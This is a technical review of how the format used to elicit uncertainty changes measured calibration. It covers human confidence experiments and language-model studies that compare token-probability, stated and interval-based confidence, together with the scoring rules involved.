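# Does the way uncertainty is elicited change how calibrated a language model appears?

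## Four ways to read a model's uncertainty, and how each is scored

A language model's wrong answers usually read much like its right ones, so it would help to have a number beside each answer giving the chance that it is correct. The usual test of such numbers is calibration, which means that claims held at 80% confidence should turn out true about 80% of the time. Developers publish little about it. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, although OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 report had included some.

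A researcher can read a model's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigns to words, have it write out a percentage, ask it whether a particular answer is right, or ask it for a range that should contain the truth. Each of these is an elicitation format, a way of asking for or measuring uncertainty. The results often disagree, so the same model can look well calibrated in one format and badly overconfident in another. This report calls that format dependence. Psychologists found it in people long before language models existed. In the best-known example, which Moore and Healy reported in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), ranges that people hold with 90% confidence contain the truth less than half the time. Whether a disagreement between formats tells us anything about the model depends on how each format works and what its score measures.

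### From text to probabilities

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, its network computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If token $v$ has logit $\ell_v$, its probability is

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_w e^{\ell_w}}.$$

Calvin University's *Logits in Causal Language Models*, a course notebook, takes students through this step on a working model. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. Before applying the softmax, the program divides the logits by a setting called temperature. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly across the tokens, and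 a lower one concentrates it on the most likely token.

Any question with a short list of possible answers can therefore be settled by comparing next-token probabilities. Lecture slides from Stanford illustrate this by classifying the sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan". The prompt ends just before the sentiment label, and the answer is whichever of "positive" and "negative" the model gives the higher probability.

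### Taking the readings

Token probability is the probability that the output distribution assigns to the tokens of an answer. For an answer of $k$ tokens, let $r_j$ be the probability of token number $j$, given the question and the tokens already written. The probability $R$ of the whole answer is the product:

$$R = r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_k.$$

Long answers get small products whether or not they are true, so researchers often use the geometric mean, $R^{1/k}$, as a length-normalised score. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.36 as a product and 0.71 after normalisation. The choice of score can change which answer counts as the model's. Suppose one option in a multiple-choice question is a single token with probability 0.3, and another has three tokens with probability 0.6 each. The short option has the higher product (0.3 against 0.22),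 but the long one has the higher normalised score (0.6 against 0.3). Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, computes both versions, as sums and averages of log-probabilities, and then applies a softmax across the options to get a confidence for each.

This procedure measures how likely the model is to produce a particular wording, which can differ from the probability that the answer is correct. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both right, but the model splits its probability between them. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by listing lettered options in the prompt and reading only the probability of the letter. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that changing the scoring context, the text placed before the answer, changes the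 score of an identical answer. Written reasoning can make the score useless as a measure of uncertainty, because once a model has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" is close to certain, whatever doubts came earlier. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had planned to compare token probabilities with stated ones, but their models reasoned in writing before answering.

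Outsiders can compute token probabilities for open-weight models, but many commercial services no longer return them. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In a post on Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a user reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash don't return them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

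Stated probability, also called verbalized confidence, needs no such access. The prompt tells the model to write an answer and the probability that it is correct. In multiple-choice tests, Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option and rescaled the figures when they did not add up to one. Stated probabilities are generated text and, like other written numbers, tend to be round. On one of their tests, 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models and 61% of those from models trained to reason at length were multiples of five, compared with less than 1% of token probabilities.

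Because the percentage consists of tokens, a researcher can also read the distribution over those tokens. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) supplies the opening "0." and reads the probability of each digit that could follow. It then averages the digits, counting each as the middle of its bin (an 8 stands for 0.85). If the model gives 60% to the digit 8, 30% to 9 and 10% to 5, the average is 0.85. This method uses token probabilities to read a stated probability, so the formats overlap. Researchers choose what to ask separately from whether to take the reply from the text or from the distribution over possible texts.

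Binary-choice confidence is the probability given to one side of a two-way question: true or false, above or below. Its best-known form is P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced. They let the model answer a question, then show it the question again together with the proposed answer, offer the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read the probability of "(A)". In Phalod's version the prompt asks for the words themselves, and the computation adds up the probability of the common spellings of each. If these sums are $p_T$ and $p_F$, then

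$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_T}{p_T + p_F}.$$

P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" divided by the total it gives to "True" and "False", ignoring all other tokens. A model that gives 30% to "True", 10% to "False" and 60% to other tokens therefore gets a P(True) of 0.75. The proposed answer need not come from the model. In one test by Michael and colleagues, the answers came from a dataset, half of them deliberately false, and the models only had to state how likely each was to be right.

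When the answer is a number, uncertainty can also be elicited with intervals. In interval production, the model gives a lower and an upper bound meant to contain the truth with a requested probability, usually 90%. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests models this way on 1,000 forecasting questions, such as how large the year's silver deficit would be. In interval evaluation, someone else supplies the range and the model states the probability that the truth lies inside it. This is a binary-choice question about a range, but it draws on the same knowledge as interval production. A life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues combines parts of both tasks. The model guesses a person's age at death, the researchers set a margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and the model states how likely its guess is to fall within that margin.

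An interval can also be built from token probabilities rather than written out by the model. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on estimation questions whose answers are powers of ten, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The constructed intervals took in the most probable exponents until their total probability passed the requested level. For GPT-4o-mini, the written 90% intervals contained the truth 63% of the time and the constructed ones 85%.

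Agreement among repeated samples is a fifth reading. The researcher asks the same question several times, perhaps ten, at a temperature above zero, and takes the share of the most common answer as the confidence. Answers that differ only in wording have to count as the same, and such matches are harder to identify for paragraphs than for numbers. The method estimates how much the model's answers vary, so an error that the model makes every time gets a confidence of 100%. Researchers also combine this method with other readings. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* picks the majority answer from several attempts, then averages the probabilities that the model stated in the attempts that reached it.

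### Scoring confidence in an answer

Suppose a model has answered $N$ questions, with confidence $c_i$ in answer $i$, and let $z_i$ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The simplest summary is average confidence minus average accuracy. Michael and colleagues found 88% confidence and 79% accuracy across their tests, or 9 points of overconfidence. Here too much confidence on hard questions can cancel too little on easy ones, and expected calibration error (ECE) avoids that by sorting the answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence:

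$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

$|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and the other two terms are their accuracy and mean confidence. The absolute value stops errors in different bins from cancelling, but it also hides the direction of the error. The result also depends on how the bins are chosen. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while Michael and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for a confidence of exactly 1.

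Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the standard example of a model that is calibrated but doesn't discriminate. It reports 0.7 every time and is right 70% of the time, so its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help find the mistakes (AUROC 0.5). Conversely, a model that reports 0.99 on all its right answers and 0.98 on all its wrong ones has an AUROC of 1, but if only 60% of its answers are right, its ECE is about 0.39. A simple rescaling could fix the second model's calibration, but no rescaling can help the first model separate right answers from wrong ones, because it gives them all the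 same confidence.

The Brier score is sensitive to both properties:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines as a rule under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If the chance of being right is $p$ and the report is $q$, the expected Brier score is $p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$, which is smallest when $q = p$. ECE has no such guarantee, since a model can bring it close to zero by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer.

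Both ECE and the Brier score also depend on accuracy. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with models that always report the same confidence. If two models always report 0.95, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.35, even though they express confidence identically. When Yang and colleagues compared models on questions that both got right or both got wrong, the ranking often reversed. Comparisons of formats can have the same problem. P(True) and a stated probability can refer to the same answer, which holds accuracy fixed, but an interval test and a multiple-choice test have different built-in chances of success.

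### Scoring an interval

For intervals the counterpart of accuracy is coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. Intervals requested at 90% should reach 90% coverage. A model could manage that with nine absurdly wide ranges and one absurdly narrow one, so researchers add the Winkler interval score. For an interval from $l$ to $u$, a true value $y$ and a requested probability of $1-\alpha$, it is

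$$S_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l - y)\,\mathbf{1}[y < l] + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y - u)\,\mathbf{1}[y > u].$$

Each bracketed term is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the interval's width plus, if the truth falls outside the interval, a penalty of $2/\alpha$ times the distance to the nearest bound. Lower is again better, though Gneiting and Raftery reverse the sign and treat the score as a reward. For a 90% interval, $2/\alpha$ is 20, so raising the upper bound by one unit always adds 1 to the width and reduces the penalty by 20 whenever the truth lies above the new bound. This lowers the expected score as long as the chance of such a miss exceeds 5%. The best bounds therefore leave a 5% chance on each side, as an honest central 90% interval does. Qin and Andriushchenko apply the formula to logarithms, because otherwise a few questions about very large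 quantities would dominate the average.

### Three meanings of overconfidence

All these scores can show that confidence is too high, but "overconfidence" covers several different errors. Moore and Healy distinguish three. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student believes she got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high relative to others. Overprecision is being too certain that one's belief is accurate. A student who passed but was sure she had failed was overprecise, even though she underestimated her performance.

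Confidence in a single answer does not distinguish overestimation from overprecision. Moore and Healy use the example of asking whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. Someone too sure of "liqueur" overrates both their knowledge and their chance of scoring the point, and cannot make one error without the other. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results with language models. Overplacement needs a comparison group, which a model lacks. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) supplied one by having models answer in the persona of an expert, a layman or a random person and comparing the overconfidence in each role with the model's own. Intervals isolate overprecision best, because the width of a numerical belief can be wrong even when its centre is right.

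### One belief in several formats

Suppose a model's belief about the length of a river is a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 km and a standard deviation of 100 km. "Belief" here means a single distribution that governs every reply, which real models may not have. This distribution gives an 84% probability that the river is shorter than 1,100 km, a 68% probability that it is between 900 and 1,100 km, and a 90% interval of about 836 to 1,164 km.

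Now suppose that over many such rivers the model's guesses are right on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of 200 km. The belief is then half as wide as it should be, which is pure overprecision. The example also covers a token reading if the model's answers follow the same distribution as its belief. The result of that reading then depends on how finely the answers are rounded.

| Reading | Claim | Confidence | Holds | Gap in points |
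| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability, answers to the nearest 10 km | "1,000 km" is right | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| Token probability, answers to the nearest 100 km | "1,000 km" is right | 38.3% | 19.7% | 18.6 |
| Binary choice | Shorter than 1,100 km | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 |
| Stated probability for a supplied range | 900 to 1,100 km | 68.3% | 38.3% | 30.0 |
| Interval production at 90% | 836 to 1,164 km | 90.0% | 58.9% | 31.1 |

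The same mistaken belief therefore shows 15 points of overconfidence in the binary choice, 30 in the supplied range, 31 in the produced interval, and only 2 in the finest token reading. The supplied range shows exactly twice as much as the binary choice because, for a symmetric belief, the probability of landing within 100 km of the centre is twice the probability of landing below the upper bound, minus one, so any error in the one-sided figure doubles in the two-sided one. The threshold matters just as much. If the binary question is whether the river is shorter than 1,000 km, the model correctly gives a probability of 50% and shows no overconfidence. With this belief, no single threshold can reveal more than about 16 points.

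The interval score penalizes the error. At the 90% level, the model's interval averages about 1,250, while an interval of 671 to 1,329 km, which fits the real errors, averages about 825. The score also penalizes an interval that is too wide, with 500 to 1,500 km averaging about 1,020.

Scores can thus differ between formats by arithmetic alone, even if the format has no effect on the underlying belief. A single, stable, overprecise belief can produce both a low ECE on true-or-false questions and poor coverage on intervals. To show that the format itself changes the answer, experimenters have to work out what one belief would imply in each format and then find a difference beyond that. For example, suppose a model gave 84% for "shorter than 1,100 km" and then offered 950 to 1,050 km as its 90% interval. A normal distribution that narrow puts more than 99.9% of its probability below 1,100 km,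 so the two replies could not both come from it.

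## Experiments on people: the same belief asked for in different forms

Psychologists who study confidence have long relied on quizzes with two options per question. Juslin, Winman and Olsson give the example of whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population. The participant picks a country and states a confidence between 50% (a pure guess) and 100%. Average confidence was commonly higher than the share of right answers. Researchers proposed various mental biases to explain this, such as a tendency to search memory mainly for evidence that supports the favoured answer.

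Some of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Quiz writers like questions whose obvious answer is wrong, such as whether Rome or New York is further north (Rome is, although its winters are milder). Someone who uses a clue that is normally sensible, such as climate, will do badly on a quiz full of these questions and look overconfident. Researchers can avoid this by drawing questions at random from a defined set, such as all pairs of countries.

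*Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson, 1999) and *Overconfidence* (Klayman, Soll and colleagues, 1999) both compared question formats. On randomly drawn two-choice questions, people's average confidence was close to their accuracy. When people gave 90% intervals, the intervals contained the truth less than 45% of the time, an overconfidence of more than 45 percentage points.

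Unlike in the river example, a single overprecise belief probably doesn't explain both results by itself. If beliefs are normal distributions and 90% intervals contain the true value 45% of the time, answers to a yes-or-no question whose threshold is one standard deviation from the centre of the belief should still be overconfident by about 20 points. This is only a rough check, because thresholds vary and very easy or very hard questions show little bias. A better experiment would use the same range in both formats.

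### Three ways to request one interval

Even among requests for intervals, wording matters a great deal. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, compared three ways of asking for an 80% interval. The first asked for the range directly. The second asked separately for a number that the truth had a 90% chance of being above and a number that it had a 90% chance of being below. The third added a middle estimate to those two questions. All three define the same interval, but overconfidence ranged from roughly 40 percentage points for the single range to under 20 for the best alternative.

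Soll and Klayman also calculated how wide the intervals should have been, given how far off people's estimates were. Some intervals were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If errors are normally distributed, an 80% interval that narrow would contain the truth 39% of the time, which roughly matches their worst result.

### Judging the same intervals

Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, noticed that earlier studies had compared one-sided questions about a belief with two-sided intervals. They therefore had one group of people produce intervals and another group judge those same intervals, which to their knowledge nobody had done before.

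Forty undergraduates took part, 20 in each group. The experiment used the populations of 188 countries from a United Nations database. Each producer gave 120 intervals for randomly chosen countries, 40 at each of three levels of certainty that the interval contained the population (50%, 75% and 100%). Producers had to give the smallest interval that met the requested level.

The researchers then paired each judge with one producer. The judge saw all 120 of that producer's intervals in random order. Each interval appeared as a statement that a country's population lay between two figures, and the judge gave the probability that the statement was true, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Nobody received feedback.

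Both groups dealt with the same intervals, so coverage was identical and any difference in overconfidence came from the confidence levels. The levels requested from the producers averaged 75%. The judges gave lower probabilities on average, though still about 10 points too high. The producers were significantly more overconfident than the judges (p = 0.004). The producers widened their intervals as the requested level rose, but not by enough.

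Afterwards the judges produced their own intervals for the same countries. Although they had just assigned fairly realistic probabilities to 120 ranges, they were about as overconfident as the first group (the difference was far from significant). Practice at judging ranges evidently did not teach them to produce better ones.

The design has a weakness, however, because the judges rated intervals centred on someone else's guess, and a person with a different guess should give such an interval a lower probability. Suppose the producer and the judge both hold beliefs half as wide as they should be, as in the river example, and their errors are independent. The judge would then give the producer's 90% intervals an average probability of 42%, even if both people report their beliefs faithfully and the format has no effect.

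Hansson and colleagues attribute the format effect to the small samples of facts that people recall. On their account, the effect would disappear if the person producing an interval and the person judging it recalled exactly the same facts. Having people judge their own intervals would keep the centre the same, but they might remember how certain they had meant each interval to be.

In two further experiments, Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that having people judge intervals instead of producing them "almost abolished" their overconfidence. They also developed a procedure for constructing intervals from such judgments, which Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) describe in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*. It starts with a range around a value, which can be the participant's own guess, another person's guess or a random number.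 The participant states the probability that the range contains the answer. The next range is narrower if this is higher than the target probability and wider if it is lower. This repeats until the stated probability matches the target.

Intervals built this way were less overprecise than directly produced ones. But when the participants returned to an ordinary format, their intervals became too narrow again, as the judges' had.

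### Spreading probability over all the outcomes

Haran and colleagues designed a method called Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES) to have a lasting effect. It divides the range of possible answers into bins, and the participant gives each bin a probability so that the total is 100%. A program then calculates a 90% interval by starting from the most probable bin and adding neighbouring bins, or parts of them, until their combined probability reaches 90%. Making people consider every outcome is meant to stop them overlooking the extreme ones.

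In the first experiment, 103 people forecast Pittsburgh's high temperature a month ahead in three formats. The SPIES intervals contained the actual temperature 88% of the time, close to the 90% target. The figure was 74% both for intervals requested directly and for those built from separate questions about the lower and upper bounds, so the experiment did not reproduce the gain Soll and Klayman found from splitting the question. The SPIES intervals were wider, averaging 32°F compared with 24°F for the directly requested ones.

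SPIES intervals also had higher coverage than ordinary intervals in the other two experiments, but did not reach 90% in either. For temperatures in Washington, DC, coverage was 74% with SPIES and 29% with ordinary intervals. For the years in which 20th-century US presidents were first elected, it was 77% with SPIES and 54% with ordinary intervals.

The Washington experiment also varied the number of bins. If a person's belief stays the same, doubling the number of bins over the same range should double how many they use. People who saw ten bins gave some probability to 4.2 of them on average, and people who saw twenty used 6.4. Smaller bins therefore produced narrower intervals. So even within SPIES, the experimenter's choice of bins partly determines how uncertain people appear.

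The presidents experiment tested for a lasting effect by having people use one format for eight presidents and then the other for eight more. Ordinary intervals averaged 15.6 years wide when people gave them first and 20.8 years when they gave them after SPIES. Haran and colleagues concluded that using SPIES had changed how people arrived at their estimates.

Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, expected to confirm that the method worked but objected to how earlier researchers had tested it. Those researchers had compared intervals that people wrote with intervals that a program calculated from the percentages people assigned to bins. People may feel obliged to put a few percent in every bin, even those they consider impossible, which widens the calculated interval without making them less sure.

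They later found some support for this suspicion in two studies, in which some participants first ticked the ranges they thought possible and then filled in the bins. More than 60% of these participants assigned probability to ranges they had not ticked.

Hu and Simmons therefore measured everyone's confidence in the same way. In ten preregistered studies, with the main analyses fixed in advance, people predicted sports results or other participants' preferences. Some filled in bins first, depending on the study and random assignment. Everyone then rated their confidence in their best guess and stated how likely it was to be right, or to be within a few points of the right answer.

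In one study, people guessed how many points American football teams would score. Their guesses were within five points of the actual score 38% of the time, but on average they estimated the chance of this at 61%. Those who filled in bins gave estimates about four percentage points higher than those who only made a guess.

In most of the other studies, people also became slightly more confident after filling in bins, whether they made their best guess before or after doing so. Only one study showed any decreases, and none of those was significant. Ticking possible ranges without giving them probabilities did not produce this increase. The researchers suspect that people put most of the probability near their guess and then take this as a sign that the guess was good.

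Yet in most of the studies that allowed the comparison, the 90% intervals calculated from bins were wider than the ones people wrote. So the same exercise made people look less overconfident when researchers measured interval width, but more overconfident when they asked for a probability. Both results can hold at once. For example, a football fan can put 65% of the probability within five points of their guess and spread another 15% over very unlikely scores, which gives a high central probability and a wide 90% interval.

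The football study also let participants risk a 20-cent bonus on their guess being within five points. Their willingness to bet correlated with their stated confidence (about 0.28) but almost not at all with the width of their written intervals (−0.05), although people who gave wider intervals should have been less willing to bet. Hu and Simmons take this as a reason to distrust intervals as a measure of confidence. Their comparison somewhat favours the confidence questions, because these asked about the exact event that people were betting on.

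SPIES is a good way to get wider intervals with better coverage, but the evidence that it makes people less sure of themselves is weak. Hu and Simmons also tried to reproduce the lasting effect of SPIES on later intervals, using what they call a cleaner test, and could not.

### Answering first, or rating every option

The same contrast arises when there are only two possible answers. In a two-stage question, people choose an answer and then state their confidence in it. In a one-stage question, they divide 100% between the options without choosing first. *Elicitations of Confidence* (Campbell, 2024) compared the two forms in seven studies, the last four of them preregistered.

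Most of the questions showed two pictures of dots and asked which had more. The final study showed two computer-generated faces and asked which looked older, and it also rewarded people with lottery tickets under a proper scoring rule. The table gives average confidence in the favoured answer in the four preregistered studies, with accuracy in brackets.

| Participants and task | One-stage | Two-stage | Two-stage ratings below 50% |
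| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 247 students, dots | 71% (79%) | 55% (83%) | 31% |
| 700 online workers, dots | 72% (78%) | 65% (80%) | 15% |
| 503 online workers who chose their format, dots | 68% (76%) | 65% (81%) | 12% |
| 968 online workers, faces | 81% (69%) | 77% (67%) | 8% |

Confidence was higher in the one-stage format every time, while accuracy did not differ significantly. The higher confidence improved calibration on the dot task, where people were underconfident, but worsened it on the face task, where they were overconfident.

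The last column points to the cause. Some people picked an answer and then gave it a confidence of, say, 30%. With two options, this implies a 70% chance that the other answer is right, so they should have picked that one. They may have used the scale to show how sure they felt, with zero meaning a pure guess. The one-stage format rules out such replies because, when two probabilities add up to 100%, at least one must be 50% or more.

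When Campbell removed the ratings below 50%, the difference between formats disappeared in three of the four studies and shrank in the fourth, which was of students. Removing the lowest ratings from only one group necessarily raises that group's average, so this analysis cannot prove that the low ratings explain all of the difference. But it shows that a few people who read the scale differently can make a whole group look less confident.

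### Predictions for a language model

If language models behave like people, they should be close to calibrated on randomly drawn two-choice questions about numbers, but their 90% intervals for the same numbers should contain the truth much less than 90% of the time. This difference in calibration has to be larger than a single belief would produce when reported in both forms. An experimenter can check this by asking a model for the probability that a quantity exceeds each of several thresholds. The 90% interval implied by these probabilities should be wider than the one the model gives when asked directly.

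A model that produces a 90% interval should also give that interval a lower probability when asked to judge it. Researchers can test this better with models than with people. They can have a model produce an interval, then show it to the same model in a new conversation that doesn't include the first and ask how likely it is to contain the truth. The model cannot remember its earlier reply, but it draws on the same knowledge for both. If its confidence drops from 90% to 60%, the cause cannot be a difference between two people's guesses. If its confidence stays near 90%, the result from Hansson and colleagues may owe more to that difference than to the format.

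Smaller changes to the request should matter too. Asking a model for the two bounds separately should usually produce wider intervals than asking for a range. Asking it to fill in bins should produce even wider intervals, with the width depending on the size of the bins. After filling in bins, the model should also state a slightly higher probability that its best guess is close to the truth.

Asking a model to judge ranges first should not improve the intervals it produces later in the same conversation. The human evidence on asking about bins first is split. The presidents experiment suggests that later intervals would be wider, while the failed replication suggests they would not change.

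On two-option questions, a model should report lower confidence when it answers first and then rates its answer than when it divides 100% between the options. In people, this difference came largely from ratings below 50%, so a model that never gives such ratings should show little or no difference.

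## Experiments that set token probabilities against stated probabilities

A language model's stated probability for an answer can be compared with the token probability it assigns to that same answer, a comparison that isn't possible with people. Between 2022 and 2024, four groups of researchers disagreed about which number to trust, partly because they used similar names for different measurements.

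### Conflicting results, 2022 to 2024

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested language models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. When the prompt listed lettered options, the largest model's probabilities for the letters were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included solved examples.

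This result didn't hold after a small change of format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", the largest model chose it too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration fell. Giving the model twenty solved examples didn't help.

The same researchers briefly tried models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the replies that people prefer. RLHF is a form of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. These models' token probabilities looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests, so the main problem was that the probabilities had become too extreme.

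In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) recommended stated probabilities for models with this kind of training, which are the models most people use. They asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. GPT-4's stated probabilities had a lower ECE than its answer probabilities on trivia (0.024 against 0.078), science questions (0.201 against 0.219) and TruthfulQA (0.350 against 0.445). Claude 1 was an exception on the science questions, where its stated probabilities had the higher ECE (0.265 against 0.216).

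However, many of these assistants did not offer token probabilities, so the answer probabilities in this study are really agreement among ten samples.

A month later, in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same two signals. They had GPT-3.5 reason through questions from five tests and then state its confidence. The stated confidence separated right from wrong answers little better than chance, with an average AUROC of 0.56. Agreement among five sampled answers did better, with an average AUROC of 0.73. The gain was largest on school arithmetic problems, where AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.93.

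Stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%. On the arithmetic problems, GPT-4 stated 100% confidence in every answer and got 93.6% of them right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was therefore only 0.064, but its stated confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The two studies' results differ less than they appear to. Agreement among samples mainly improved the ranking of answers. Its ECE was 0.187, slightly worse than the 0.178 that Xiong and colleagues got by asking for several guesses with a probability for each. Differences between the tasks probably also explain some of the disagreement. Tian and colleagues asked for short facts, which a model can get wrong in the same way every time, while a faulty calculation often comes out differently on each attempt.

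Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, found that token probabilities were a better guide than stated confidence to whether an answer was right. They told four models to write "certain" or "uncertain" after each answer. They also averaged the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and counted the model as certain if the average was above a cut-off, chosen because it worked best on a separate part of the same dataset. A verdict was correct if it was "certain" for a right answer or "uncertain" for a wrong one. On questions that people had typed into Google, ChatGPT's token probabilities gave the correct verdict 67% of the time, while its written verdicts were correct 53% of the time.

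The advantage of token probabilities was larger on unusual questions. Models are better at naming a celebrity's parent than at naming the celebrity when given the parent, who is usually less famous. For ChatGPT, the advantage was 15 points on questions that asked for the parent and 20 points on questions that asked for the child.

But the cut-off gave the token probabilities an advantage because it took account of how hard the questions were. ChatGPT answered only 13% of the questions about children correctly, so labelling every answer "uncertain" would have been right 87% of the time. Labels based on the token probabilities were right 88% of the time, and labels based on the model's own words were right 68% of the time. Most of the lead on unusual questions could therefore come from the cut-off reflecting the dataset's difficulty, even if the token probabilities did little to distinguish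 correct answers from incorrect ones.

Ni and colleagues also compared the two signals answer by answer and found only weak rank correlations, between 0.13 and 0.38 depending on the model and dataset.

### The same answer after different prompts

These studies also differed in the text before the answer. Kim and Kang reviewed twelve published comparisons, which used fifteen methods to measure the model's probability. Nine methods used a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and six used one that did. In four cases, the papers did not report whether the prompt asked for confidence, so the reviewers inferred it from the method.

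To test whether the elicitation method matters, an experimenter has to keep the answers the same, because a new prompt usually produces new answers, and those alone can change the scores. Kim and Kang did this by collecting one set of answers and scoring it repeatedly.

The study tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral, Ministral 3 and two generations of Qwen. The questions came from TruthfulQA and from sets of trivia, science and exam questions, giving 20 combinations of model and dataset with 734 to 1,155 questions each. The prompt, written by Tian and colleagues, asked for a short guess and the probability that it was correct.

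For each question, the researchers kept the guess, the stated probability and the label for whether the guess was right. They placed the same guess after each of three texts and computed the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The first text was the bare question followed by "Answer:", with the guess at the start of the model's reply. The second had the same words, but moved "Answer:" into the model's reply. The third was the full confidence prompt, with the guess after "Guess:", where the model had originally written it.

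To compare the signals, they subtracted the ECE of the token probabilities from the ECE of the stated ones:

$$g = \text{ECE}_{\text{stated}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{token}}.$$

With token probabilities read after the bare question, the average size of the gap between token and stated probabilities was 0.304 in ECE and 0.145 in AUROC. Reading them after the confidence prompt instead moved the gap by 0.287 in ECE and 0.189 in AUROC. The choice of text therefore mattered about as much as the difference researchers had been trying to measure. On each measure, the better signal switched between token and stated probabilities in 8 of the 20 combinations, with data clear enough to rule out chance under both readings.

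The token probabilities ranked answers better after the confidence prompt than after the bare question in all 20 combinations, and their average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. A simple rescaling could not have caused this rise, because AUROC depends only on ranking. The stated probabilities were the same in both comparisons. Their average AUROC was 0.702, better than that of the token probabilities after the bare question but worse than after the confidence prompt.

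The average token probability changed even more, rising from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the confidence prompt. Token probabilities were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and overconfident in all 20 after the confidence prompt. Their average ECE hardly changed (0.309 and 0.308) because calibration improved in some combinations and worsened in others, as low probabilities suit hard questions and high ones suit easy questions. The confidence prompt improved calibration in 8 of the 10 combinations where the model answered more than half the questions correctly, but in none where it answered fewer than half correctly.

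Recalibration did not carry over well from one prompt to the other. Kim and Kang fitted a correction curve to the scores from the bare question and applied it to the scores from the confidence prompt, then did the reverse. In every combination, the Brier score was worse than with a curve fitted to scores from the matching prompt, by 0.12 to 0.15 on average with one common method.

### Which words make the difference

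The confidence prompt differs from the bare question in several ways, so the researchers added its parts one at a time. They scored the same answers after four versions of the prompt, using each version once with the label "Answer:" and once with "Guess:". The table gives averages over the 20 combinations.

| Text before the answer | AUROC, "Answer:" | AUROC, "Guess:" | Mean token score, "Answer:" | Mean token score, "Guess:" |
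| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.185 | 0.229 |
| Request for a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.562 | 0.582 |
| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.612 | 0.732 |

Most of the improvement came from telling the model to give only a short guess. Asking for a probability raised the scores but had almost no effect on the ranking when the label was "Guess:". When Kim and Kang compared the full prompt with one that asked only for a short guess, the gap moved by just 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, and the winner never clearly changed.

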